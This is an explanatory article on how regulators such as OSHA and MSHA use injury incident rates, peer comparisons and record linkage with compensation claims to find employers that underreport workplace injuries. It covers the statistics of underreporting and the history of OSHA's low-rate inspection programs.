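# Using Incident Rates to Find Firms That Underreport

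## What an incident rate is and why a low one is ambiguous

Laws in many industries require firms to report injuries, equipment failures and other harmful events in their operations to a government agency, since no agency has enough inspectors to watch every site. But reporting an event can hurt the firm, which gives it a reason not to report. To find firms that may be underreporting, some agencies divide each firm's number of reports by the amount of work it did, compare this incident rate with those of similar firms, and send an inspector where the rate is implausibly low.

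### Rates, peer groups and expected counts

An incident is an event that a rule requires a firm to report or record. American employers must log a workplace injury if it leads to lost work time, restricted duties, a transfer to another job, loss of consciousness or medical treatment beyond first aid, according to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), a study by the audit office of the US Congress. A cut that needs stitches is therefore logged, but one that needs only a bandage is not.

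An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, which is the amount of activity during which an incident could have happened, such as hours worked, miles driven, or flights flown. Comparing firms by the number of incidents alone is misleading because a firm with 5,000 workers can have more injuries than a firm with 50 even if it is the safer place to work.

For workplace injuries the standard formula comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the statistical agency of the US Department of Labor. In BLS's *How To Compute Your Firm's Incidence Rate for Safety Management* it runs:

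incident rate = (number of cases × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 equals the hours 100 employees work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, so the rate is cases per 100 full-time workers per year. A firm with 3 cases in 150,000 hours has a rate of 3 × 200,000 ÷ 150,000 = 4.0. Employers can use the same formula for any subset of cases. One common version, the DART rate, counts only cases that led to days away from work, restricted duties or a job transfer.

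The denominator should include only hours worked. BLS tells employers to leave out vacation, sick leave and holidays, even when they are paid. If workers on salary or commission keep no time records, employers may estimate their hours from schedules or assume eight hours a day. The firm reports its own hours as well as its own cases. If the firm in the example wrongly counted 15,000 hours of paid leave as work, its rate would fall from 4.0 to 3.6 even if its log included every case.

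A firm's incident rate becomes useful when compared with that of a peer group, the set of firms with similar work and hazards. The firm's expected count is the number of incidents it would report at its peer group's rate, given its own exposure. If the peer group's rate is 6.0, the firm with 150,000 hours has an expected count of 6.0 × 150,000 ÷ 200,000 = 4.5. It reported 3, two-thirds of the expected count. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses the same kind of ratio to track infections that patients catch in hospitals. CDC's *The NHSN Standardized Infection Ratio (SIR)* (2021) defines it as the number of infections reported divided by the number predicted from a standard population, after adjustment for factors that affect risk. A ratio below 1.0 means that fewer infections were reported than predicted.

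How low a firm's rate looks depends a good deal on which peers it is compared with. BLS illustrates its method with an invented manufacturer of construction machinery, ABC Company, which has 200 employees and logs 7 cases in 400,000 hours, a rate of 3.5. In the example, the average rate for the whole industry is 4.5, which gives an expected count of 9. The average among firms with 50 to 249 employees is 6.5, which gives 13. ABC Company is therefore 2 cases below the expected count by the first comparison and 6 below by the second.

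BLS also gives the spread within the size band. A quarter of the establishments have a rate of 1.9 or less, the median is 4.9, and a quarter have 11.3 or more. Because the upper quartile is about six times the lower one, a firm with half the average rate is not unusual. To find unusual firms, an agency has to look for low outliers, meaning firms whose counts are further below their expected counts than chance would readily explain. A small firm can easily go a year with no injuries by luck.

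BLS concludes from these figures that ABC Company has a lower rate of injury and illness than most manufacturers of its size. That is correct if ABC Company and its peers recorded every injury and illness they should have. But the figures would be the same if ABC Company had the average number of injuries, 13, and recorded only 7 of them.

### Reported rate, true rate and completeness

The difficulty comes down to one line of arithmetic. Let reporting completeness be the share of reportable incidents that a firm actually reports. Then:

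reported rate = true rate × reporting completeness

A firm's reported incident rate (reported cases divided by hours) equals its true rate (all cases divided by hours) multiplied by the completeness of its reporting (reported cases divided by all cases), provided every report describes a real incident. An agency concerned with danger wants to know the true rate, and one concerned with honesty wants to know the completeness, but neither can be calculated from the reported rate alone.

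Take a firm with a true rate of 6 that reports half its cases, and another with a true rate of 3 that reports all of them. Both have a reported rate of 3. Any number of other firms would look the same, as these four do, each with 400,000 hours worked:

| True cases | True rate | Completeness | Reported cases | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.0 | 100% | 6 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 75% | 6 | 3.0 |
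| 12 | 6.0 | 50% | 6 | 3.0 |
| 24 | 12.0 | 25% | 6 | 3.0 |

Statisticians meet the same problem in counts of disease, traffic accidents and absent workers. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) sets out the usual model. The true number of events follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events, with mean λ. Each event has a probability p of being recorded. The reported count then also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean λp, so the data can be used to estimate λp but not λ and p separately. Brennan and colleagues note that the data are therefore always consistent with p = 1, meaning that every event was reported.

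Collecting more reports does not separate a firm's true incident rate from the share of incidents it reports. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, observe that the likelihood, the probability of the observed data given those two values, is the same for every pair with the same product. Ten years of filings from one firm would give a precise estimate of its reported rate, but how dangerous the firm is and how many incidents it leaves unreported would be as uncertain as after the first year.

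The model assumes that every event has the same chance of being recorded, independently of the others, which is doubtful for a firm that records broken arms and leaves out sprains. The identity holds for the averages without this assumption, however the firm chooses which events to omit.

To separate the two unknowns, an analyst needs outside information. Stoner and colleagues list two options: a set of observations known to be complete, or a prior estimate of the average reporting rate. Their own work on tuberculosis in Brazil used a prior estimate because nobody had complete local counts. An analyst can also use a factor that affects reporting but not the events themselves, but this is weaker than it sounds. Brennan and colleagues simulated 50 observations in which one factor drove the events and an unrelated factor drove the reporting, which is about as clean as such data get. Over 5,000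 runs at each setting, the 95 percent interval for the effect of the reporting factor always included zero, so an analyst could not have said whether the factor made reporting better or worse.

Comparison with a peer group is also a way to bring in outside information, since it uses the other firms' rate as a guess at the true rate of the one in question. But the peers' rate is itself a reported rate. Dividing the identity for the firm by the identity for its peers gives:

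firm's reported rate ÷ peers' reported rate = (firm's true rate ÷ peers' true rate) × (firm's completeness ÷ peers' completeness)

A firm that reports injuries at half its peers' rate may have half their true injury rate, may report half as large a share of its injuries, or may be at about 70 percent of its peers' level on both. Peer comparison can only detect a firm that reports less completely than its peers. If every firm in an industry reports half its injuries, the ratios between their rates don't change, and no firm stands out.

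An agency's count can also be incomplete without anyone concealing cases. Before the agency counts a case, the worker has to mention it, the employer has to judge that the rule covers it, and someone has to enter it correctly. If 90 percent of cases get through each of these steps, the agency counts only 73 percent, even if no one lies. In a GAO survey of doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who treat injured workers, 67 percent had observed workers who feared discipline for reporting an injury, and 41 percent thought that company officials' misreading of the recordkeeping rules affected the accuracy of the records. BLS interviews with employers about their recordkeeping also identified confusion over the rules as one possible cause of missing cases. Some of the pressure is deliberate, though. More than a third of the practitioners in the GAO survey said that company officials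 or workers had asked them for inadequate treatment that would keep an injury off the log.

### Inspecting high rates and inspecting low rates

Agencies use incident rates to choose whom to inspect in two opposite ways. In high-rate targeting, an agency inspects the firms with the highest rates because they seem dangerous. It treats the reported rate as the true rate, or at least assumes that reporting is about equally complete across firms, and its inspectors look for hazards such as unguarded machines and missing handrails. In low-rate targeting, the agency inspects the firms with the lowest rates because they may be underreporting. It uses the peer group's rate as its best estimate of a firm's true rate and treats the shortfall as possible missing reports, so its inspectors check the firm's records. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) currently does both. Under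 its *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025), it draws up a list of establishments with elevated DART rates and a random sample of those with low ones.

A low rate is more suspicious in some trades than in others: a foundry with no injuries is more surprising than an accounting office with none. OSHA reasoned this way in its *Injury and Illness Recordkeeping National Emphasis Program (RK NEP)* (2009), supposing that unrecorded cases were most likely at low-rate establishments in industries with historically high rates.

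High rates can mislead too. In the notes to its *Establishment Specific Injury and Illness Data (Injury Tracking Application)*, OSHA warns that it does not believe the figures for the highest-rate establishments are accurate in absolute terms, and that it would be a mistake to call those establishments the most dangerous in the country. One reason is that employers make errors in the data they submit. Typing 15,000 hours instead of 150,000, for example, would turn a rate of 4.0 into 40.

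The more serious problem with high-rate targeting is that it rewards underreporting. Suppose an agency inspects every firm with a rate above 5.0. Two firms each have 200,000 hours worked and 6 injuries, so the true rate of both is 6.0. One logs all 6 injuries and gets an inspection. The other logs only 4, so its reported rate is 4.0 and it avoids inspection, even though it is just as dangerous and less honest.

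In late 1981, US federal inspectors began checking a manufacturing plant's injury records on arrival to decide whether to go further. If the rate of lost-workday injuries was below the national average for manufacturing, the inspector could leave without looking at the plant itself. Ruser and Smith (1988), in *The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries*, compared how reported rates changed after 1981 in states and industries with and without the procedure. Using data on 3,059 plants that had no inspection, they estimated that reported rates fell by 5 to 14 percent at plants potentially subject to it. A plant can get under the average by preventing injuries or by not recording them, and a fall in the reported rate alone does not show which happened. GAO's *Occupational Safety & Health* (1988) took the study as evidence of underreporting, and cited it for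 the narrower finding that employers who wanted to avoid inspection left out up to 7 percent of lost-workday injuries in high-hazard industries.

GAO could also examine worksites that the exemption would normally have spared a full inspection, because OSHA had begun to inspect every tenth worksite in full regardless of its rate. Of 148 such inspections, 50 were at worksites with below-average rates. Inspectors cited 60 percent of those 50 for at least one serious violation, compared with 76 percent of the worksites at or above the average. The sample is small and a violation is not an injury, but a below-average rate was evidently poor evidence that a worksite was safe.

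Low-rate targeting counters the incentive to underreport, because it makes an implausibly clean record a reason for a visit. It does not remove the incentive altogether. BLS publishes average and quartile rates by industry and size, so a dangerous firm can report enough injuries to stay near its industry's average and avoid both the high-rate and low-rate lists. The burden on a firm that really is safe should be modest if the inspector only wants to see its records, and much greater if the agency treats the low rate itself as an offense.

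### Telling a safe firm from a silent one

Since the rate cannot settle the matter, an agency needs evidence that does not pass through the firm's own decision to report.

- A records inspection tests completeness directly: inspectors rebuild the list of injuries from medical files, compensation claims and interviews with workers, and compare it with the firm's log, as GAO described in 1988.
- An independent record of the same events allows a check from outside the firm, as when researchers matched individual cases in the BLS injury survey with state workers' compensation cases, work that BLS's *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* reviews.
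- A count of incidents too serious to hide, deaths above all, gives a separate reading of danger: Mendeloff and Gray (2020), in *Measuring Workplace Risks across States*, found that the US states with the lowest reported injury rates in construction tended to have high death rates.

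## Workplace injuries: OSHA's inspections of low-rate employers

Two OSHA programs have used low injury rates to choose workplaces to inspect. Site-Specific Targeting, OSHA's main program of planned inspections outside construction, includes a random sample of low-rate workplaces. The Recordkeeping National Emphasis Program, which ran from 2009 to 2012, began by sending inspectors mainly to low-rate workplaces in dangerous industries to check whether their injury logs were complete. The emphasis program came closer to a direct test of low-rate targeting, and OSHA and employers' lawyers drew opposite conclusions from it.

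### Site-Specific Targeting

The current program depends on Form 300A, the yearly summary of a workplace's injury log. Under a rule that OSHA (2016) issued and has since amended, establishments must submit this form every year if they have 250 or more employees, or if they have 20 to 249 employees and are in an industry that OSHA designates. An establishment is a single workplace, such as a factory or nursing home, so a company may have to file many forms.

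The latest version of the program, directive CPL 02-01-067, took effect on May 20, 2025, and lapses after two years unless OSHA replaces it. From the forms for 2021 to 2023, OSHA draws up four lists:

- **High rate:** establishments with elevated DART rates in 2023. Manufacturing has one cutoff and all other industries share another, because average rates vary widely between industries.
- **Rising rate:** establishments whose rate was at least twice the private-sector average in 2022 and kept rising from 2021 to 2023.
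- **Low rate:** a random sample of establishments with low DART rates in 2023, which OSHA inspects to verify the data that employers send in.
- **Non-filers:** a random sample of establishments that owed OSHA a form for 2023 and did not send one.

OSHA included the non-filers because, if it inspected only establishments with high or suspiciously low rates, a dangerous employer could avoid an inspection by not filing the form.

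Each local area office gets a list of establishments in its district and works through it in cycles. Software picks 5 to 50 establishments at random for each cycle, and the office must finish a cycle once it starts, apart from a few permitted carryovers. The office removes any establishment that has had a comprehensive inspection in the past 36 months. It also removes members of the Voluntary Protection Programs and a similar scheme for smaller employers, which both recognize good safety management. Otherwise, inspectors have little discretion over which employers to inspect.

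The criteria for the low-rate list are looser than its rationale would suggest. The directive gives no figure for what counts as low, and it does not limit the list to dangerous industries, so a low-rate warehouse in a fairly safe industry is as eligible as a low-rate slaughterhouse.

The inspection procedure also fits high-rate workplaces better than low-rate ones. Inspectors examine the whole workplace, whichever list it came from. They review three years of injury logs, summaries and incident reports, then walk through the site, paying particular attention to areas where the records show injuries. If an employer has left injuries off the log, inspectors who follow it will pay less attention to the places where those workers were hurt, though employee interviews and hazards in plain view can correct for this. Inspectors should also judge whether the employer's safety management can deal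 with "the elevated rate of injury and illness at the worksite", which a low-rate site does not have. For the records, the directive refers inspectors to OSHA's general field manual and does not tell them to rebuild a low-rate employer's log from medical or payroll files. A low-rate employer therefore goes through a full safety inspection even if its log is honest, but if it has underreported, inspectors may not make the comparison with those files that would reveal it.

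OSHA conducted 652 inspections under the program between April 7, 2023, and December 12, 2024. It reported that they found more violations per inspection and a larger share of sites out of compliance than its other planned inspections outside construction, with about the same rate of serious violations. OSHA took this as a sign that the program uses its staff effectively. But the directive combines the figures for all four lists, and the violation counts include hazards such as unguarded machines as well as falsified logs. Readers therefore cannot tell from these figures whether the low-rate inspections found any underreporting.

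OSHA could use data it already has to compare the share of low-rate sites with unrecorded injuries to the share among high-rate sites. Inspectors enter the same program code, SSTARG23, for every establishment, but area offices also link each inspection to the establishment's entry in the targeting software. An outside researcher could approximate the comparison by matching inspections to the rates that OSHA publishes for individual establishments. The two shares could be compared because inspectors follow the same procedure for all four lists.

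### The Recordkeeping National Emphasis Program

For several years before 2009, OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting program covered low-rate establishments in high-rate industries. In September 2009, OSHA moved them into a separate one-year pilot program that dealt only with recordkeeping. Academic studies had found that employers' logs missed many injuries, and GAO was examining the same question for Congress. OSHA also knew that the vast majority of its major recordkeeping cases had started with a complaint or a referral. The pilot was its first attempt to find incomplete records through planned inspections.

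OSHA based its selection rule on its hypothesis about low-rate establishments in high-rate industries. Eligible establishments had at least 40 employees and a reported DART rate between 0.0 and 4.2 for 2007. They also had to belong to one of 19 industries that BLS listed among those with the highest rates, or to one of two that OSHA added. The 19 industries included foundries, nursing homes, couriers, airlines and soft drink makers, and their average DART rates ranged from 5.7 to 8.1. No area office received more than five sites.

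One of the two additions was poultry processing. OSHA cited a 2005 GAO report, which noted that the reported injury rate in meat and poultry plants had fallen from 29.5 per 100 workers in 1992 to 14.7 in 2001, a drop steep enough to raise doubts about the data. GAO had also pointed out that many of the people who clean these plants work for contractors. BLS did not count them in the meat and poultry industry, although their work could be even more hazardous than production work. OSHA therefore also added the industry code that covered the cleaning crews. A plant that hands its most dangerous work to a contractor can lower its rate without preventing or hiding any injuries, because some of them are then recorded in the contractor's log.

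A rate of 4.2 was low only for these industries, since it was about twice the national average. Using one cutoff for all of them also made the test uneven. A rate of 4.2 was about half the industry average for slaughterhouses (8.1) and about two-thirds of the average for nursing homes (6.2). It was about three-quarters of the average for pet stores (5.7), which is an ordinary result. Many of the eligible sites were also small. A nursing home with 40 full-time employees would expect about 2.5 cases in a year, so some would have none by chance.

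The inspection itself was much more thorough than a normal look at the log:

1. The inspector recalculated the 2007 rate from the employer's own log and hours. If the result was above 4.2, the inspector skipped the rest of the records check and only walked through the site.
2. The inspector took a list of everyone who had worked there in 2007 and drew a sample: all employees at sites with up to 100, every second one at sites with 101 to 250, and every third one at larger sites.
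3. For each person in the sample, the inspector went through medical, compensation, insurance, payroll and absence records, along with any first-aid logs, rosters of workers on lighter duties and disciplinary files. If the employer sent injured workers to an outside clinic, the inspector went there too. OSHA issued a medical access order for each site to allow this.
4. From these files the inspector wrote an independent version of the log for 2007 and 2008, compared it with the employer's version and noted each difference. Inspectors also noted cases that the employer need not have recorded, but they did not issue citations for those.
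5. The inspector interviewed the person who kept the log, managers and first-aid staff, and at least 10 to 20 employees depending on the size of the site. Inspectors picked the employees most likely to have been hurt, as well as anyone with unexplained absences.
6. Finally, the inspector toured the main work areas to see whether the hazards were consistent with the log.

The first step was a design mistake because it exempted employers from the records check when their own logs showed clear signs of false reporting. If an employer had told OSHA that its rate was 2.0 and its log showed 6.0, the inspector only had to ask for an explanation and write it down. OSHA reasoned that the program covered low-rate sites and this was no longer one. The agency dropped the rule when it revised the program a year later.

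### What the inspectors found

The program started slowly. OSHA planned about 300 inspections for the first year, according to ISHN's trade press report *Employee interviews to be part of OSHA's recordkeeping scrutiny campaign*. In February 2010 OSHA reissued the directive and extended the program to two years. That August it suspended inspections to adjust how it chose targets.

Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), an advocacy group, obtained the inspection figures through a Freedom of Information Act request. It counted 142 inspections from October 2009 to early August 2010. OSHA's total was 153, but according to PEER's *OSHA Job Safety Record Initiative Implodes* (2010), that figure counted 11 inspections twice. PEER was not neutral, since it was representing a former OSHA recordkeeping expert who was challenging his dismissal.

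Inspectors found recordkeeping violations at 78 of the 142 sites, or 55 percent. At another 21 they found only other safety violations, and at 43 they found no violations. OSHA reported unrecorded and mis-recorded cases at more than half of the establishments.

The inspected sites were an unusual sample of American workplaces. Oregon, which runs its own inspection program and did not have to take part, accounted for 49 of the 142 inspections. Nursing homes accounted for 42. Sixty-four sites had fewer than 50 employees, and only 28 had 100 or more. PEER complained that inspectors had not visited a single refinery, chemical plant, shipyard or paper mill. None of these industries was on the list OSHA used to select sites, because their reported rates were not among the highest. If most firms in a dangerous industry leave out injuries, the industry's average reported rate falls, and the industry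 may no longer qualify as a high-rate one.

In the Seattle region, which includes Oregon, 11 of 56 inspections (20 percent) found no violations of any kind, compared with 32 of 86 (37 percent) in the rest of the country, including 6 of 10 in Texas. Employers in the Northwest may have kept worse records, but it is at least as likely that inspectors there looked harder. The opening and closing meetings were no more than three calendar days apart at 58 sites and at least three weeks apart at 46. A short visit may be enough for a nursing home with 45 employees, but the 55 percent figure probably depends in part on how much time inspectors had.

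*Under-recording of work-related injuries and illnesses* (Fagan and Hodgson, 2017), the published account of the whole program, reports a slightly lower figure, with recordkeeping violations at close to half of the facilities inspected. In interviews, employees cited fear of reprisal and employers' disciplinary programs as the main reasons injuries went unreported. Later inspections in the poultry industry found that the practices of employer-run medical units at the plants also encouraged both workers and employers to leave injuries unreported.

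Fagan and Hodgson acknowledge that many high-risk establishments keep honest records, but they conclude that the lower an establishment's reported injury rate, the more likely it was to have left injuries out. If that pattern holds among establishments of the same size and industry, a low rate is some evidence of underreporting, though the rate alone cannot prove whether an establishment's records are honest.

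### The 2010 revision and the dispute over it

When the program resumed in late September 2010, OSHA changed its target to establishments with reported rates above 4.2 and below 8.0, a little under the cutoff for its high-rate inspection list.

| | 2009 version | 2010 version |
|---|---|---|
| Reported DART rate | 0.0 to 4.2 | above 4.2, below 8.0 |
| Rates used to choose sites | 2007 | 2008 |
| Logs reviewed | 2007 and 2008 | 2008 and 2009 |
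| Industries | 19 high-rate industries, plus poultry processing and animal support services | High-rate manufacturing, plus the same two additions; nursing homes where an office had too few eligible factories |
| Largest eligible employer in each area | No special treatment | Always inspected |
| Recalculated rate above 4.2 | No records check | Records check goes ahead |

OSHA looked for a different kind of dishonest reporting in each version of the program. In 2009 it suspected employers whose rates were too low to be believed, while in 2010 it suspected employers who had lowered their reported rates just enough to stay off the inspection list. Targeting high-rate employers creates an incentive to do the latter, though not for an employer with a true rate of 2. But a rate between 4.2 and 8.0 was quite normal in industries with averages of 5.7 to 8.1. The revised program therefore inspected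 sites with fairly ordinary rates, using nearly the same procedure as before, so those sites form a rough comparison group for the first version, although OSHA did not set them up as one.

Accounts of the program's findings conflict. Eric Conn, who headed the OSHA practice at the law firm Epstein Becker Green, relied on a report that OSHA had sent to Congress. He wrote that the original program had produced about 40 percent more violations and 60 percent more penalties than the revised one, and that the revised one had found less under-recording per inspection. He concluded that OSHA's leaders had exaggerated the problem. Ogletree Deakins, another law firm that advises employers, stated that the revised program had found a higher rate of non-compliance than the original. The firm also complained that OSHA had rejected its inspectors' first findings and widened the criteria until the agency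 got the answer it expected.

Both statements could be true if the firms used different data or different measures. Conn wrote after the program had ended, when he could draw on OSHA's final figures. The share of sites with at least one violation can also go up while the number of violations per site goes down.

If Conn is right, his figures are better evidence for low-rate targeting than against it. OSHA moved from sites with low rates to sites with ordinary rates, and inspectors found less. This agrees with Fagan and Hodgson's conclusion that under-recording was more likely where rates were lower. Two of the other changes should have led inspectors to find more. OSHA had shifted toward manufacturing because inspectors had found more non-compliance there, and it had begun doing the records check at sites whose logs did not match the rates they had submitted.

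The comparison is still weak. The revised program automatically included the largest eligible employer in each area, and large companies are more likely to have trained staff who keep the log. By then employers had also had a year's warning that OSHA was checking records, so some may have corrected their logs. Separating the effect of the rate from these changes would require inspections of both kinds of site in the same year, in the same industries and by the same inspectors.

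### What a comparison group would show

Inspectors found violations at 55 percent of low-rate sites, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the same inspectors would find at sites with ordinary rates. The figure for ordinary sites could easily be high. LexisNexis (2014) summarized a study of Washington State employers that took part in the yearly BLS injury survey. Thirty-eight percent of the establishments underreported their injuries and illnesses in the 2008 survey. Only 11 respondents, about one in ten, followed all four recordkeeping rules that the researchers measured: using OSHA's criteria to decide which cases to record, recording them on time, classifying their severity correctly and including injuries to temporary workers.

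Almost all of the Washington employers (90 percent) broke some rule, but 38 percent underreported. The 55 percent result among OSHA's low-rate employers would therefore be better than that of Washington's ordinary employers if OSHA's inspectors counted every late entry and misclassified case as a violation, but worse if they counted only missing injuries. OSHA's description of the results, "unrecorded and mis-recorded cases", covers both missing injuries and recording errors. For low-rate targeting, the most important cases are those that are missing or recorded as less serious than they were. For example, a sprain that led to a week of light duty drops out of the DART rate if the log shows it only as medical treatment.

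OSHA already had a possible comparison group. Each year it audited the injury records of about 250 establishments, chosen to represent roughly 130,000 worksites in high-hazard industries. GAO reviewed these audits in 2009. A consulting firm hired by OSHA had analyzed the audits of records for 2003 to 2005 and estimated that the records were over 90 percent accurate, both for all recordable cases and for DART cases. OSHA cited this figure to defend using the data to select inspection targets.

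An accuracy rate above 90 percent can be consistent with violations at about half of the low-rate sites if the 90 percent refers to cases, as the wording suggests. If each case has a 90 percent chance of appearing on the log, independently of the others, an establishment with six recordable cases has a 47 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of missing at least one. With seven cases, the chance is 52 percent. The violations could therefore reflect occasional omissions by many employers whose recordkeeping is fairly good.

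The audits were also less demanding than the 2009 inspections. Inspectors checked the records of a random sample of workers, much as in the later program, but interviews with workers were optional. GAO calculated that inspectors held interviews in about half of the 753 audits, and that in 72 percent of those they interviewed fewer workers than the procedure recommended. All other information came from the employer. Even if both groups of employers were equally honest, a simple comparison of the audits with the low-rate inspections would be expected to show more missing cases in the inspections, because those inspectors were better equipped to find them.

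A fairer test would use only the audits. OSHA chose the audited sites at random, so they included establishments with low, ordinary and high reported rates, and inspectors followed the same procedures at all of them. Without any new inspections, OSHA could sort the sites by reported rate within each industry and see whether records were less complete at the low end. The test would be more reliable with the changes GAO recommended and OSHA agreed to, which included mandatory interviews and substitutes for workers who could not be reached.

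The number of inspections matters too. Suppose the true share of sites with missing cases is 55 percent among low-rate employers and 45 percent among the rest. With 142 inspections in each group, a standard significance test would detect this difference only about 40 percent of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would require nearly 400 inspections in each group. If a quarter of the 753 audited sites had low rates, a test on the audits would detect the difference about two-thirds of the time. The chance would have been lower in the emphasis program's first year, even with a comparison group of equal size.

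A count of violations is also a poor measure of reporting completeness. For example, a nursing home with 100 full-time employees might report 3 DART cases when the industry's rate of 6.2 gives an expected count of 6.2. If inspectors rebuild the log and find one missing case, the home has committed a violation, and in a tally like PEER's it counts the same as a home that left out ten injuries. But the missing case accounts for less than a third of the shortfall of 3.2. The rest may come from a safer workplace, luck, or injuries that inspectors could not find.

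Summed over all the low-rate sites, such figures would show how much of the gap between reported and expected injuries came from missing records. Low rates would be a good sign of underreporting if the cases that inspectors found closed most of the gap, but if those cases closed only a tenth of it, most low-rate employers would be safe or lucky. The 2009 inspectors collected nearly all the information for this calculation, because they compared their own version of each log with the employer's and sent the worksheets to OSHA's statistical office. The directive asked that office for a descriptive report of the results. The published accounts give violation rates, which do not show how much of the gap came from missing records.

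### Old records and missing forms

Delay weakens even a well-aimed records check. In GAO's 2009 example, OSHA might not ask a worker hurt in January 2007 about the injury until the summer or fall of 2009. The agency took a year to collect the data and up to nine more months to carry out the audits. Some inspectors told GAO that they rarely learned of unrecorded injuries from interviews, because many workers had left the company and others had forgotten the details. The current program has the same problem. An establishment listed for its low 2023 rate could be inspected in early 2027, more than three years after the last of that year's injuries.

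Delay also limits OSHA's ability to cite employers for omissions. In April 2012 a federal appeals court ruled in *Volks* that OSHA could not cite an employer for failing to record an injury once about six months had passed. The emphasis program had expired two months before the ruling, so its inspectors could still cite employers for injuries missing from logs that were one or two years old. GAO reported in 2021 that the number and type of recordkeeping violations OSHA cited had changed around the time of the ruling and of a 2015 revision of the recordkeeping rules. Inspectors today generally cannot cite an employer for an injury missing from a 2023 log, but they can use the log to learn how the employer keeps its records and then look for recent cases that OSHA still has time to cite.

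Low-rate targeting also cannot reach employers who submit no data. GAO estimated in 2021 that OSHA had received no summary data for more than half of the establishments required to file. Because these establishments have no reported rate, they can come to OSHA's attention only through the sample of non-filers or a complaint. A company that wants to hide a bad record may find it simpler to skip the form than to falsify it. In GAO's view, the missing data also put at risk the main purpose of Site-Specific Targeting, which is to inspect the establishments with the highest rates. The missing data do less harm to the industry averages that OSHA uses to judge which rates are low, because those come from the separate BLS survey.

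In 2014 OSHA introduced a rule requiring employers to report any acute injury or illness that leads to inpatient hospitalization, so it no longer waits for a yearly summary to learn of these serious cases. Michigan, which enforces its own workplace safety rules, adopted the requirement in 2015. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization*, a study of Michigan employers, was the first to examine compliance with the requirement, either federally or in a state. Compliance can be checked more reliably for hospitalizations than for sprains and cuts because the hospital keeps its own record of each patient and employers have less room to argue about whether the injury was serious enough to report.

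## Mine injuries: checking company filings against compensation claims

American mines report each injury to the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal agency that inspects them. Researchers can therefore check whether the injuries for which miners claimed compensation also appear in the companies' filings. In Kentucky, California and Illinois, many were missing. These comparisons show a good deal about which injuries companies leave out, but less about whether a mine with a low reported rate is likely to be underreporting.

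### What mines have to report

Part 50 of MSHA's regulations requires companies that operate mines to notify MSHA of serious accidents immediately. They must also file Form 7000-1 within 10 working days of every injury or diagnosis of an illness, according to *Mining Injury and Employment Statistics*, a guide from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). The criteria for a reportable injury are much the same as OSHA's. Contractors who do certain types of work on mine property must file too.

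Exposure data come from a second form, 7000-2, on which the operator reports the number of employees, the hours they worked and the coal they produced. The form is due within 15 days of the end of each quarter. MSHA uses the two forms to calculate an incident rate and a severity measure, which gives more weight to serious injuries. A mine can lower both figures by overstating its hours, as the Seventh Circuit noted in *Big Ridge, Incorporated v. Federal Mine Safety and Review* (2013).

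Even small mines have to file injury reports, whereas the OSHA rule exempts the smallest establishments. A high injury rate brings more inspections and can raise the cost of insurance for workers' compensation, the state-regulated system that pays injured workers' medical bills and part of their lost wages.

### How record linkage works

Compensation claims are a useful check because a miner has a financial reason to file one, whatever the operator tells MSHA. Record linkage matches the two sets of records in four steps:

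1. **Select the mining claims.** Compensation records use their own codes for industries and jobs, so researchers have to decide which codes cover work at a mine. Eastern Research Group, a consulting firm that studied mine reporting for the Department of Labor, compiled a list of California's industry names and descriptions for its study.
2. **Translate the codes.** The two systems may describe the same injury differently. Eastern Research Group built conversion tables for the injured body part, one for Kentucky and one for California.
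3. **Compare the records.** Researchers look for a filing that agrees with the claim on details such as the worker, the employer, the date and the body part. A shared personal identification number makes this much easier. Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden*, had such a number and treated two records for the same person as one injury if their dates were within seven days of each other. Without one, researchers can score each pair of records by how well the fields agree and accept the pairs above some threshold.
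4. **Count the claims without a match.** These are the candidates for unreported injuries.

If the rule for matching claims to company filings is too strict, a wrong date or a misspelled employer name makes a reported injury look unreported. If the rule is too loose, it may treat two different injuries to the same miner as one, which hides an omission.

Even with perfect matching, some unmatched claims would not be violations, because companies were never required to report those injuries. For example, a mining company's truck driver may be hurt on a public road, or an insurer may pay for a clinic visit that involved only first aid.

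*Mining Injuries 2012–2019*, by NIOSH researchers Heberger and Wurzelbacher, compares the total number of accepted compensation claims in 35 states with MSHA's injury count for the same states, without matching individual cases. MSHA counted 35,747 injuries, 45 percent fewer than the 65,220 claims, but part of that gap arose because the claims covered more workers. They came from an estimated 215,000 workers a year, while MSHA's figures, which left out contractors and office staff, covered about 151,000. Per 100 workers, there were 3.8 claims and 3.0 reported injuries, a gap of 22 percent.

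Some of the remaining gap probably reflects underreporting. State compensation systems count an injury as lost-time only after four to eight days away from work, while MSHA counts it after one. MSHA should therefore have a higher lost-time injury rate than the insurers, but its rate was 1.36 per 100 workers and theirs was 1.53. However, the insurers' workforce included drilling contractors, so it may have been in more dangerous jobs.

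### Illinois, Kentucky and California

The most detailed linkage study covers Illinois. Researchers at the University of Illinois at Chicago (UIC), led by Robert Cohen, took claims filed with the state's compensation commission from 2001 to 2013 and looked for a Part 50 report of each one. They identified 5,653 cases among mining employees, matched 1,923 (34 percent) to a report, and counted the rest as unreported, according to UIC's *Majority of mining-related injuries and illness in Illinois go unreported*.

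Part 50 reports captured 43 percent of acute injuries but only 6 percent of chronic injuries and illnesses, according to the Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Completeness of Injury and Illness Reporting* (2016), which summarizes the project's final report. Operators reported falls and accidents with moving objects fairly well, but they reported few of the conditions caused by years of chemical exposure or repeated strain. Because a lung disease may be diagnosed long after a miner has left the mine, and the operator may never hear of it, acute injuries are the better test of whether operators report what they know.

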